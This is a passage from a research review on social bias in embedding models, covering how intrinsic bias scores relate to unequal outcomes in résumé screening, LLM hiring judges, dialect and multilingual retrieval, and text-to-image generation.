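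The intrinsic score may also be measuring something other than bias. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), by Yadav, an employee of the staffing company Randstad, audited six sentence embedding models that could be used for job matching. It scored each model by the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within each occupation, counting a lower cosine as more bias. Retraining a model to reproduce another model's output lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.60. But when Yadav subtracted the average vector from every biography's vector or removed the strongest shared directions, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed.

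The score only compares men's biographies with women's, so it would also fall if retraining moved all biographies further apart, regardless of sex. Yadav therefore did not treat the drop as conclusive by itself. Yadav also did not test whether the drop changed any job recommendations.

Some auditors measure bias in one model and study decisions made by another. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested embedding models for bias but studied recruitment decisions in chat models, so they call the embedding result indirect evidence.

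### Systems that rank by similarity alone

Measured bias should predict unequal outcomes best when a system ranks by cosine similarity with no further training, because the ranking then depends only on the vectors. For vectors of length 1, replacing a man's name with a woman's changes the score against an advert with vector q by q · (v_woman − v_man). In the worked example, the score falls by 0.16, from 1.00 to 0.84.

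*Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) reports a test in German, Spanish, French and Portuguese, in which many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. Switching the form used in a query changed the ranking of matching titles in every model, and also changed how accurate the ranking was. Part of this effect may be grammatical, because nouns of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors whether or not they refer to people.

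In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) compared intrinsic and extrinsic measures in two versions of CLIP and one of BLIP-2, another image-text model. In one experiment, they took photographs of Asian, Black and White women and men and calculated how much closer each photograph was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. Then they had the model retrieve the 500 nearest of about 20,000 words, each in a short neutral sentence, and averaged people's ratings of how positive those 500 words are. They ran similar experiments using text to retrieve pictures. Across 114 analyses, the average rank correlation between the association score and the retrieval result was 0.83.

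A strong correlation is unsurprising, since both numbers are calculated from the same cosines. The correlation was about the same, at 0.86, with general pictures of animals, objects and scenes. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not automatic, because it varies between groups. In one text-to-image experiment with BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men, perhaps because Asian men are mentioned less often in the training data.

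These correlations also describe differences within each group. Among photographs of Black women, for example, those with more negative associations retrieved more negative words. An auditor would want to know how much worse the results are for Black women than for White women, which these correlations alone do not show. The association scores did differ between the groups, and Black women's were the most negative on average.

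None of these studies compares different text embedding models' association scores with the shares of women and men on the shortlists those models produce. The argument that the two are closely linked in résumé search therefore relies mostly on the arithmetic of cosine similarity and on results from other kinds of search.

### Necessary, sufficient or contributing?

Discussions of this evidence often conflate three claims: that embedding bias always produces unequal outcomes, that unequal outcomes cannot occur without it, and that it makes inequality larger or more likely in some systems.

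Embedding bias is not sufficient to produce unequal outcomes. In the worked example, the gender difference between the résumés had no effect once the advert was neutral. Chat models provide a parallel, although here the associations come from the models' answers, not their vectors. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight chat models to guess people's social status from their Chilean surnames. Seven gave significantly more weight to high status for elite surnames than for common ones, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was 62 percentage points.

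The same models then scored otherwise identical profiles for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid. The surname's effect was practically zero in five models, including Gemini, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. Models with stronger associations did not reliably favour elite names more (correlation 0.20), although eight models are too few for a precise estimate. The main profiles also came with explicit weights for the relevant evidence, which left less room for surnames to affect the scores than a vague request to pick the best candidate would.

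Outcomes can also be unequal without embedding bias. When the association score in Katô and Miyao's coreference experiment was zero, a gap of about 0.1 remained in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. This result is only suggestive, because individual words can still be biased when the average score is zero. Biased labels are a clearer example, because a system can learn from them to treat groups unequally even if its embeddings contain no stereotype.

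Another part of the system can be biased too. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied chatbots that answer questions using a retrieved document. They asked questions whose correct answer could be a man or a woman, such as a request to name a famous athlete known for breaking records. Their bias score was the share of documents or answers about women minus the share about men. They retrained one embedding model into 20 versions with different levels of gender bias and connected each to six language models.

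The language models were themselves biased towards men, so a neutral embedding model did not produce balanced answers. For Llama 405B to give balanced answers, the retrieved documents had to score +0.32, or roughly two documents about women for every one about men.

The claim that embedding bias contributes has good support. In the same experiment, the bias of the chatbot's answers rose in a roughly straight line as Kim and colleagues changed the bias of the embedding model:

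answer bias = s × embedding model's bias + language model's own bias + error

Here s is the sensitivity, meaning how much of a change in the embedding model reaches the answers. Because Kim and colleagues kept the language model and the documents fixed, the changes in the answers must come from the embedding model. The matched coreference results and Maity and colleagues' mediation analysis of image classes also support a causal contribution. However, the bias score in the chatbot experiment is based on the top retrieved document, not on distances between vectors, so an association test might not have predicted these results.

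How much embedding bias contributes to unequal outcomes depends on the system. The chatbots were highly sensitive to gender bias in the embedding model but less sensitive to political bias, and their sensitivity to political bias varied considerably between language models. A supplier therefore cannot work out how unequal a customer's product will be if it knows only how biased its embedding model is.

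## What happens to job applicants screened with embeddings?

Researchers have tested whole hiring searches to see how applicants fare. Most build their own search and enter matched résumés, but one group obtained millions of records from a company whose software screens real applicants.

### From résumé to shortlist

A résumé search embeds the job advert and every résumé, then ranks the résumés by cosine similarity to the advert. It keeps those above a cut-off, such as the top ten or top 10%, and recruiters may never see the rest. Yadav describes embedding models as the backbone of modern job matching. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on interviews with several companies that use language models in hiring. In the test, an embedding model picks the best-matching résumés and a language model then summarises them for recruiters.

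Some screening systems embed the full text of a résumé, including the name. In the pipeline that Yashwant and colleagues built, a language model first extracts fields such as role, skills and education from each résumé, and the system embeds only those fields. The extraction probably leaves out a name at the top of the page.

### The first large audit

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports the first large audit of such a search. Wilson and Caliskan tested E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, three embedding models that ranked among the best open ones at the time. All three were made by further training the language model Mistral-7B. The search matched 554 public résumés with 571 job adverts in nine occupations, including chief executives, accountants, engineers and secondary school teachers.

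Wilson and Caliskan copied each résumé under 80 first names, 20 each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The surname was always Williams, because about as many Black as White Americans have it. The copies differed only in the first name, so a fair search would pick each group equally often. For every advert, they kept the top 10% of résumés. They then tested whether one group appeared significantly more often than another for each of three models and nine occupations, which gave 27 tests per comparison.

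| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

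These percentages are shares of tests, not selection rates for applicants. Suppose a search picks 1,600 résumés, 840 with White names and 760 with Black names. The difference is statistically significant, but Black candidates are selected at 90% of the White rate, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule. This test would count the same in the table as one with a much wider gap.

The clearest result is that Black men lost to White men in every test. The gender result is harder to interpret because women's names did better than men's within each race, but men's names did better more often when Wilson and Caliskan combined the races. The overall preference for men therefore deserves less weight than the preference for White names.

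The models' preferences did not match the makeup of each occupation's workforce. They favoured women's names in some tests for engineering jobs, although only 15% of American workers in that category are women. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models treat White and male as a default, instead of applying stereotypes about particular occupations. If they are right, rewriting a job advert to remove wording that favours men would not be enough to protect applicants.

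Small differences in score can decide which applicants pass the screening, because résumés' scores are close together. Before Wilson and Caliskan added any names, résumés from the advertised occupation scored on average only 0.044 higher than résumés from other occupations.

### Name frequency and résumé length

The result for race depends on how common the names are. In the main test, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often in text as the Black men's names, to reflect the relative sizes of the US White and Black populations. Wilson and Caliskan then repeated the test with White names about as common as the Black names. This time, Black names were favored in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%.

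This reversal suggests that the models respond to how common a name is in text at least as much as to the race it signals. The first test may still be more relevant to applicants. If Black applicants more often have names that are rare in text, a search that penalises rare names will put them at a disadvantage, even if it does not respond to race itself. But the size of that disadvantage is uncertain, because Wilson and Caliskan could only estimate how common the names were. Mistral has not released its training text, so they counted names in Dolma, OLMo's training text. Some of the names, such as May and Hope, are also ordinary words, which makes them harder to count accurately.

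A name has more influence on a short résumé, but not always in the same direction. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé to a name and a job title, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63.0% to 85.2%, and the whole increase came from tests that favoured women. With these short résumés, 62.9% of the race tests favoured White names and 33.3% favoured Black names.

The audit's most important limit is that names were the only signal of race and gender. Real résumés can also signal them through schools, addresses and word choice. Women more often wrote "cared" or "volunteered" and men "repaired" or "competed" in research that Wilson and Caliskan cite. They expect models to pick up such signals, so a search could still disadvantage a group after an employer deletes the names.

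The audit also covered only two races and two genders, and cut off long résumés after 1,300 tokens (words or word fragments). *TPL research on AI hiring bias sparks critical conversation* (2025), from the Tech Policy Lab, which Caliskan co-directs, adds that the models had no further training on hiring data. A recruitment company that trains its own model on résumés and job adverts might get different results.

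### Commercial models

Seshadri and colleagues, some of whom work for the AI company Cohere, tested four commercial embedding models: two from OpenAI, one from Cohere and one from Mistral. They used 525 artificial résumés and 1,175 from a public collection, with 100 first names for each of the same four groups.

The favoured group depended on the model. With Cohere's model, White women were 48% of the time the most common group in the top 10% of results, and Black men 4% of the time. With Mistral's model, White men were the most common group 73% of the time and White women 5% of the time. An employer could change which applicants are disadvantaged by switching supplier.

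On average, only 3.7% of individual adverts had a statistically significant imbalance between the groups. When Seshadri and colleagues combined the adverts for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.7%. They attribute most of this rise to the larger samples, which make smaller imbalances significant. Wilson and Caliskan's tests also combined adverts, so their 85% probably includes some small differences.

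Seshadri and colleagues also changed the name on one résumé at a time and checked whether it stayed on the shortlist. On average, 46% of the top five résumés dropped out when the new name signalled a different gender or race, but changing to another name from the same group had a similar effect. Replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five in Mistral's model. Much of the change is therefore due to the models' general sensitivity to small edits, which is bad for applicants but is not bias against a group.

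Comparing opposite name changes helps separate bias from random instability. In Mistral's model, 63% of the résumés in the top five dropped out of it when a woman's name replaced a man's, but only 28% did when a man's name replaced a woman's. Random instability would affect both changes about equally, so the gap points to a preference for men. The other three models favored women. They also dropped more résumés when a Black name replaced a White one than when the reverse change was made.

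In the same experiment, Seshadri and colleagues also added clubs, awards and volunteering that suggested a candidate's background. Changing a White candidate to a Black one then removed 16 percentage points more of the shortlist than changing the name alone, while the reverse change removed only 3 points more. Tests that use names alone may therefore understate the disadvantage that Black applicants face.

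### Two tests from 2026

Yashwant and colleagues applied their counterfactual measures to 100 artificial candidates for each of five jobs. Language models wrote nine altered versions of each résumé, with different combinations of sex, North African origin, age, distance from work, language skills and disability. The baseline candidate was a young man who lived nearby and showed no sign of immigrant origin or disability. The pipeline used a small Google model, trained further on pairs of jobs and résumés, to embed the fields extracted from each résumé. It then kept the top ten candidates.

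Of the 90 checks, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. The alterations raised the average score slightly, by 0.001 to 0.007.

The flip rate understates how often shortlisted candidates lost their place. It was 3.2% for the two least stable versions, below the 5% limit, but it was calculated over all 500 candidates, most of whom were never near the top ten. Of the 50 who were on a shortlist, 8 (16%) lost their place.

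The extraction step may have acted as a safeguard by removing many of the signals before the system embedded anything. Comparing the pipeline with and without that step would show how much it helps. Each altered version changed at least two traits, so the audit cannot separate the effect of disability, for instance, from that of language skills. Yashwant and colleagues present the audit as a worked example of their method, not as evidence about a deployed system.

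Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), who work for the freelancer marketplace Malt, created a larger test for hiring searches in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*. It contains 4,019 artificial profiles in five languages, based on patterns in 660,000 real ones. For 669 of the profiles they made a "twin" that differs only in grammatical signs of gender, such as pronouns, word endings and job titles. They ranked each twin against the same unaltered competitors, which avoids the main weakness in Yashwant and colleagues' flip rate.

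Switching the gender barely changed anyone's rank in English and Dutch, in any of the 11 embedding models. It often changed who reached the top ten in French, Spanish and German, which have more grammatical gender. The table covers four of the models, tested on detailed project descriptions. "Overlap" is the share of cases in which both the masculine and feminine versions reached the top ten, out of those in which at least one did. "Direction" runs from −1, where every change in rank favours the masculine version, to +1, where every change favours the feminine one.

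| Model | Overlap: French, Spanish, German | Direction: French, Spanish, German |
|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 0.20, 0.41, 0.25 | −0.99, −0.98, −0.97 |
| Nomic Embed (v2) | 0.42, 0.44, 0.74 | −0.82, −0.78, −0.70 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.83, 0.80, 0.72 | −0.22, −0.21, −0.46 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | 0.74, 0.53, 0.73 | −0.04, +0.12, −0.10 |

A woman who describes herself in the feminine could therefore lose work to an equally qualified man if a French client used the E5 model. Arctic Embed, the best of the 11 models at finding suitable freelancers, ranked masculine and feminine profiles almost equally overall. Jouanneau and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy and fairness need not conflict. However, Arctic Embed's rankings were unstable. In Spanish, when at least one twin profile reached the top ten, the other missed it almost half the time.

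The steady English rankings are compatible with the earlier audits because the English twins differ only in a few pronouns and have no names. The test mainly covers office work in technology, and only one person checked the twins. The main lesson for employers is that a model that passes an audit in English may still treat applicants unequally in French.

### Language models as judges

Some employers might have a language model assess each résumé instead of using embeddings. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested whether 14 language models would recommend inviting applicants to a phone interview. They used 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name, and later added comparisons by gender. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended interviewing applicants with White names 2.1 percentage points more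 often than those with Black names, and men 1.9 points more often than women.

The later models had the opposite bias or no significant bias. Nine of the 13 favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four had no significant racial gap. Ten of the 12 tested for gender favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap.

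The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave higher estimates for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average, while differences by race were less consistent. Part of the gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones "empathetic". When the wording was identical, three of the four models tested still gave higher estimates for résumés with a man's name, title and pronouns in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but only one did in the role of a senior expert.

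In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models rated a résumé lower when it had a name on it, whichever group the name suggested, and others rated it higher. Kitahara and Yamaguchi had models play job seekers and rate their interest in a job advert. The models rated subtly exclusionary adverts lowest when playing Black job seekers, while gender made almost no difference.

The direction of bias therefore differs between the two kinds of system. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models mostly favoured White names, whereas most of Gao and colleagues' recent language models slightly favoured Black names or had no racial preference. Gao and colleagues think developers changed the direction in the later stages of training. E5-Mistral was built directly on a basic model that had not gone through those stages, which might explain part of the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this. Neither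 of the 2026 embedding tests compared Black and White names, so their results can't be compared directly with Gao and colleagues' results.

The hiring audits are also not fully independent, because Wilson and Caliskan, Seshadri and colleagues, and Keita and colleagues all drew on the same public collection of résumés. According to Keita and colleagues, its uploader took the example résumés from a commercial résumé-building site, so they may not resemble the ones employers receive.

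### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real applicants instead. The Stanford-led team obtained records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022.

The pymetrics tool is not known to use embeddings, so the study cannot show whether embeddings disadvantage anyone, but it can show what happens when one vendor screens applicants for many employers and how an audit can miss unequal results. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier on game behavior to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. It recommends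 applicants who score above 0.5, or 58% of applicants for the average position.

Bommasani and colleagues found that no racial group fell below the four-fifths threshold when they pooled all the positions. But when they examined each position separately, as US guidelines intend, many had adverse impact, meaning that a group fell below the threshold and the gap was statistically significant.

| Measure | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
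|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rate relative to White applicants, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one such position | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Applications sent to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most favoured one there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The widely reported figures of 26% and 15% are shares of applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article by the research team, describes them as shares of applicants, but the paper's figures for applicants are 31% and 19%.

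Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a finance job, and another 100 of each apply for a warehouse job. The tool recommends 40 Black and 60 White applicants for the finance job, a ratio of 0.67, and 60 Black and 50 White applicants for the warehouse job. Across both jobs, it recommends 100 Black and 110 White applicants, a ratio of 0.91, although the ratio for the finance job is well below the threshold.

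Testing many positions will produce some false alarms, so Bommasani and colleagues applied a statistical correction. With it, they found adverse impact against White applicants in only 0.5% of positions, so chance is unlikely to explain the 10.6%. However, only 40% of applicants stated their race, and the team had no independent measure of how well anyone would have done the job. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation but does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law.

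The results were unequal even though applicants gave no names or life histories in the games and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. Deleting names from résumés therefore doesn't guarantee equal results in an embedding search, although any remaining gap could be much larger or smaller than in the games.

### One tool, many employers

A rejected applicant can normally get a fresh assessment by applying to another employer, but this helps less if both employers use the same tool. The pymetrics system stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer.

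Among people who applied to four positions, the tool recommended 10% for none of them. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. Bommasani and colleagues compared these rates with what would happen if each decision were independent. The probability of rejection from k positions would then be

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)

where sⱼ is the share of applicants that position j recommends. As a rough illustration, if every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, independent decisions would reject 3.1% of people from all four positions and 0.02% from all ten. The actual positions had different rejection rates, but the observed rate was significantly higher than the independent one for every number of applications.

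Some applicants would be rejected repeatedly even without a shared tool, because some are weaker than others. Bommasani and colleagues therefore looked at a field experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection was as common in that experiment as it would be if the companies decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may come from employers using a single vendor.

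The field experiment's invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had few strong or weak candidates to agree about. This weakens the comparison, because real applicants differ more, and separate tools that measured ability well would also reject some of the same people. The study of real applicants shows that their rejections are correlated, but not how much of the correlation the shared vendor causes.

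To test whether the same people would have done better elsewhere, Bommasani and colleagues ran a simulation in which 495 pymetrics models scored 939 of the applicants. Even the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 models. Because nobody applies for every job, the simulation also limited each person to models that had assessed people with overlapping job searches. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

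Embedding searches could have a similar effect. If several employers use the same model, a résumé with an unusual name or layout gets much the same vector at each of them and may score lower every time. If the employers used different models, the preferences Seshadri and colleagues found would partly cancel out, because one supplier's model favoured White women and another's favoured White men. Shared use of a model can be hard to detect, because competing recruitment products may contain the same one. No study has measured repeated rejection in embedding searches, so the size of this effect is unknown.

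Gao and colleagues report that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday, which faces a class action over alleged discrimination. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) argues that such shared tools can create a uniquely severe bottleneck to employment, which the four-fifths rule does not address. A tool could satisfy that rule at every employer while rejecting the same people everywhere. The paper proposes that the EEOC collect data on which candidates employers reject and check how often they reject the same people.

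## What happens in search, image generation and recognition?

In a résumé search, the vector describes the person the system judges. In document search, it usually represents a question, and the person who asked it gets the good or bad results. In image generation, it represents a written prompt, and the bias affects how the pictures portray people. In face matching, it represents a face, and the person at risk may never have used the system.

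### Questions in a dialect

If a question's embedding is further from the right document's when the question is asked in dialect than in mainstream English, a search service may rank that document lower, and a chatbot that looks up sources may give a worse answer.

Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested this with health questions. They had each search method rank 112,165 doctors' answers from an advice website and checked how high it placed each question's original answer. Each search scored 1/r, where r is the rank of the right answer, so first place scored 1 and second place 0.5. In one test, they used software to rewrite 4,999 questions to include features of African American English. In another, they compared 647 real questions that a classifier had identified as African American English with 659 real questions in mainstream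 English. They also had GPT-5-mini translate the 647 questions into mainstream English.

| Search method | Gap, rewritten questions | Gap, real questions | Gain from translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Llama-Nemotron (8B) | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Octen (8B) | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
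| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

Every method did worse on questions in African American English, and every gap was statistically significant except BGE-large's on real questions. A gap of 0.05 would result if the right answer fell from first to second place for one question in ten. BM25, which matches words and uses no embeddings, also did worse, so the problem is not unique to embeddings.

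It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from dialect itself. The rewritten questions contain mistakes that no speaker would make, such as "she" in place of "I", which probably widen the gap. The real questions don't have this problem, but the two groups of patients asked about different topics. Translating the real questions should have narrowed any gap caused by dialect, but it did not do so for Qwen3, Octen or OpenAI's model. The translations may have lost medical detail, or much of the gap may come from the topics. Tang and colleagues conclude that dialect alone causes a disparity, but their appendix puts the effect of natural dialect on these three models at no more than about 0.015 in either direction. The evidence for a dialect effect is therefore stronger for BGE-large and Llama-Nemotron than for the models that handle dialect best.

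### A chatbot that shoppers use

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which retrieves information from product pages and customer reviews. They asked it 720 questions through the mobile app, some with typing errors, in mainstream American English and five other dialects. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English.

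Leaving out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do, caused many of Rufus's failures. When a question about a product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108). For 69% of the questions without the verb (25 of 36), Rufus searched for other products instead of answering.

This is good evidence of a quality-of-service harm in a real product, at least for software-generated text with these features, but not of a fault in the embeddings. Harvey and colleagues built an imitation of Rufus from another language model. It also gave unsure answers more often when the question was in a minoritized dialect, and retrieval cannot explain that because the imitation had no access to product data.

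*Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, found that dialect lowered performance even when the agent had retrieved the right evidence. The test deliberately used a worst case, the highest documented density of dialect features. Still, both studies suggest that better embeddings alone would not give dialect speakers equal service.

Tang and colleagues call the lower ranking of health answers an allocative harm because it gives people unequal access to information. "Quality-of-service harm" seems a better label, since the service still responds but works less well. The harm would become allocative if a patient missed treatment as a result, but their test could not measure that.

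### Questions in less-resourced languages

*VisR-Bench* (2025) compared 15 methods of finding information in long documents in 15 languages other than English. Every type of method was clearly less accurate for Arabic, Finnish and Vietnamese than for Spanish, Italian and German.

Poor embeddings are one possible reason, but there may also be few good documents. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) suggests that missing documents matter a great deal for medical questions. When the researchers retrieved half of the documents in English and half in the language of the question, accuracy in the less-resourced languages rose to about the level of the other languages. The same mixture lowered accuracy in Spanish, French and Italian, which have more documents of their own.

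Relying on English can make answers worse when a good document exists in the user's language. *MLAIRE* (2026) compared answers based on an English passage with answers based on a passage of the same meaning in the language of the question. When the question was not in English, the English passage led to answers that were less accurate and less likely to be in the user's language. Yet *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) reports that retrieval models often favour English documents, even over those in the language of the question. A user can therefore get the less useful of two equivalent documents.

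*The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) examined a commercial AI search service and found that the language of a question affected what the service recommended to buyers. The researchers could not rule out retrieval as the cause, because the answers they collected cited no sources.

### Documents that rank lower

Search can also disadvantage people who write documents or are described in them. In *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval* (2024), researchers used questions in standard German to search Wikipedia articles written in dialects such as Alemannic and Bavarian. The performance of keyword search differed widely between varieties of the same dialect. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier research in which embedding models favoured formal writing, so people who write informally could lose readers.

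Retrieval models can also score two otherwise identical documents differently because one uses male wording and the other female. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) investigates this problem. A preference for documents about women makes sense for a search on ovarian cancer, but not for "how to become CEO", where the gender of the wording doesn't affect how useful the advice is.

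A lower search rank may be an allocative harm to an author who loses readers, and a representational harm if searchers mostly see one group in a role. Chatbots that retrieve documents can pass on representational harm in their answers. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) found that adding retrieval made chatbots' answers more biased with all three search methods tested. Keyword search returned the smallest share of stereotypical documents, 46%, but led to the most biased answers from several of the chatbots. An auditor who only counted stereotypical documents would have wrongly judged keyword search the safest method for those chatbots.

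### Image generation: the argument for unbiased embeddings

Most leading image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, each guided by the prompt's embedding. In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) argue that balanced images require an unbiased text embedding space.

Their definition of balance avoids having to decide the sex or race of an invented person. It compares the images a model makes for a plain prompt b, such as "nurse", with those it makes when the prompt also names a group aᵢ, such as "male nurse". The model is representationally balanced if, for every group,

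TV(p(b), p(aᵢ + b)) ≤ 1 − vᵢ

p(b) is the distribution of images for the plain prompt, and vᵢ > 0 is the minimum share required for group i. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If half of the images for "nurse" look just like the model's male nurses and the other half look nothing like them, the distance is 0.5, so the model meets a required share of 50% for men.

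The proof starts from an embedding of "nurse" that almost coincides with that of "female nurse", and has three steps:

1. **Similar prompts get similar treatment.** Kuchlous and colleagues assume that a small change in the embedding can change each denoising step only slightly. A constant L sets the limit.
2. **The differences stay small in total.** If the two embeddings are no more than ε / (L√T) apart, where T is the length of the denoising process, the images for "nurse" and "female nurse" differ by at most ε.
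3. **Little room is left for the other group.** They also assume that images of male and female nurses hardly overlap, with a distance of at least 1 − ε. The images for "nurse" must then be at least 1 − 2ε away from those for "male nurse".

With ε = 0.1, at most 20% of the images for "nurse" could match the model's male nurses, so the model could not meet a required share of 30%.

This proves less than the phrase "necessary condition" suggests. Balance is impossible if "nurse" nearly coincides with "female nurse", but the proof does not require "nurse" to be equally close to both groups, as most people would expect of an unbiased embedding. Kuchlous and colleagues themselves call the closeness that the proof assumes extremely strong. In CLIP, "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.973 with "female nurse" and 0.951 with "male nurse". Without knowing L, we can't tell from the theorem whether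 "nurse" is close enough to "female nurse" to make balance impossible.

### Image generation: the experiments

Kuchlous and colleagues first tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely available image generator, with prompts for 146 professions. Prompts for professions that leaned towards men in CLIP's text embeddings tended to produce more images of men, but the correlation was mild. CLIP also sorted the images into men and women, so its bias could account for part of the correlation. Stable Diffusion's training images were also unbalanced.

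To separate the effect of the embeddings from that of the pictures, they trained a small generator from scratch on 36,000 artificial photographs, with equal numbers of men and women among nurses, philosophers and people in general. They represented the prompts with the word2vec vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had studied. Two reviewers discarded the unclear generated images and sorted the rest.

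| Prompt | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" | Usable images | Share showing women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.255 | 0.441 | 109 | 59.6% |
| Person | 0.534 | 0.547 | 139 | 50.4% |
| Philosopher | 0.290 | 0.176 | 130 | 44.6% |

The images were skewed in the same direction as the embeddings, although the training pictures were balanced. The difference between nurses and philosophers is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.02 on a standard test), but the result for philosophers alone could easily be. Kuchlous and colleagues report training only one generator and did not train another with neutral vectors for comparison. About 40% of the nurses were men, so the generator would still count as balanced under their definition if the required share were 40% or less. The experiment supports the claim that biased embeddings can skew the images, but not the stronger claim that they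 make balance impossible.

An image generator can produce unbalanced images even if its embedding is unbiased. If "nurse" is equally close to "male nurse" and "female nurse", but 90% of the training pictures labelled "nurse" show women, the generator will mostly draw women, because it learns to reproduce the pictures that go with each prompt. Kuchlous and colleagues claim only that an unbiased embedding is necessary for balanced images, not that it is sufficient. A direct test of sufficiency would reverse their experiment by combining neutral vectors with unbalanced pictures.

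A whole product can also produce balanced images from a biased embedding, for example by changing "nurse" to "male nurse" in half of all requests before embedding the prompt. This kind of correction can go wrong. Kuchlous and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini imposed diversity on prompts where it was historically inaccurate.

Biased embeddings can also affect the evaluation of image generators. Developers often check whether pictures match their prompts by using CLIPScore, which is based on the cosine between their CLIP embeddings. Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses and scored each one against both job titles. For "doctor", the men averaged 0.800 and the women 0.780. For "nurse", the men averaged 0.772 and the women 0.833. A generator that drew only female nurses would therefore score 0.833, while one that drew equal numbers of each sex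 would score about 0.803. A developer who chose the generator with the higher score would choose the less balanced one. Scoring each picture against both "male nurse" and "female nurse" and keeping the higher result largely removed the less balanced generator's advantage.

The harm here is representational. Kuchlous and colleagues cite several earlier studies and consider it well established that popular generators produce unbalanced images. The evidence that embeddings cause the imbalance is much weaker, because it comes mainly from one small generator that produced 64-by-64-pixel images. Current generators may respond differently.

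### Image search and labelling

Joint image-text embeddings such as CLIP's can rank pictures for a written query, or label a picture with the closest of several possible labels.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a 2021 test in which CLIP searched a standard collection of captioned photographs using gender-neutral queries. About 6.4 of every 10 pictures it returned showed men. That number alone does not prove that the embeddings favour men, because the collection might contain more pictures of men. A measure used in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) allows for this:

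Skew = average over queries of maxₐ |log(p̂ₐ / pₐ)|

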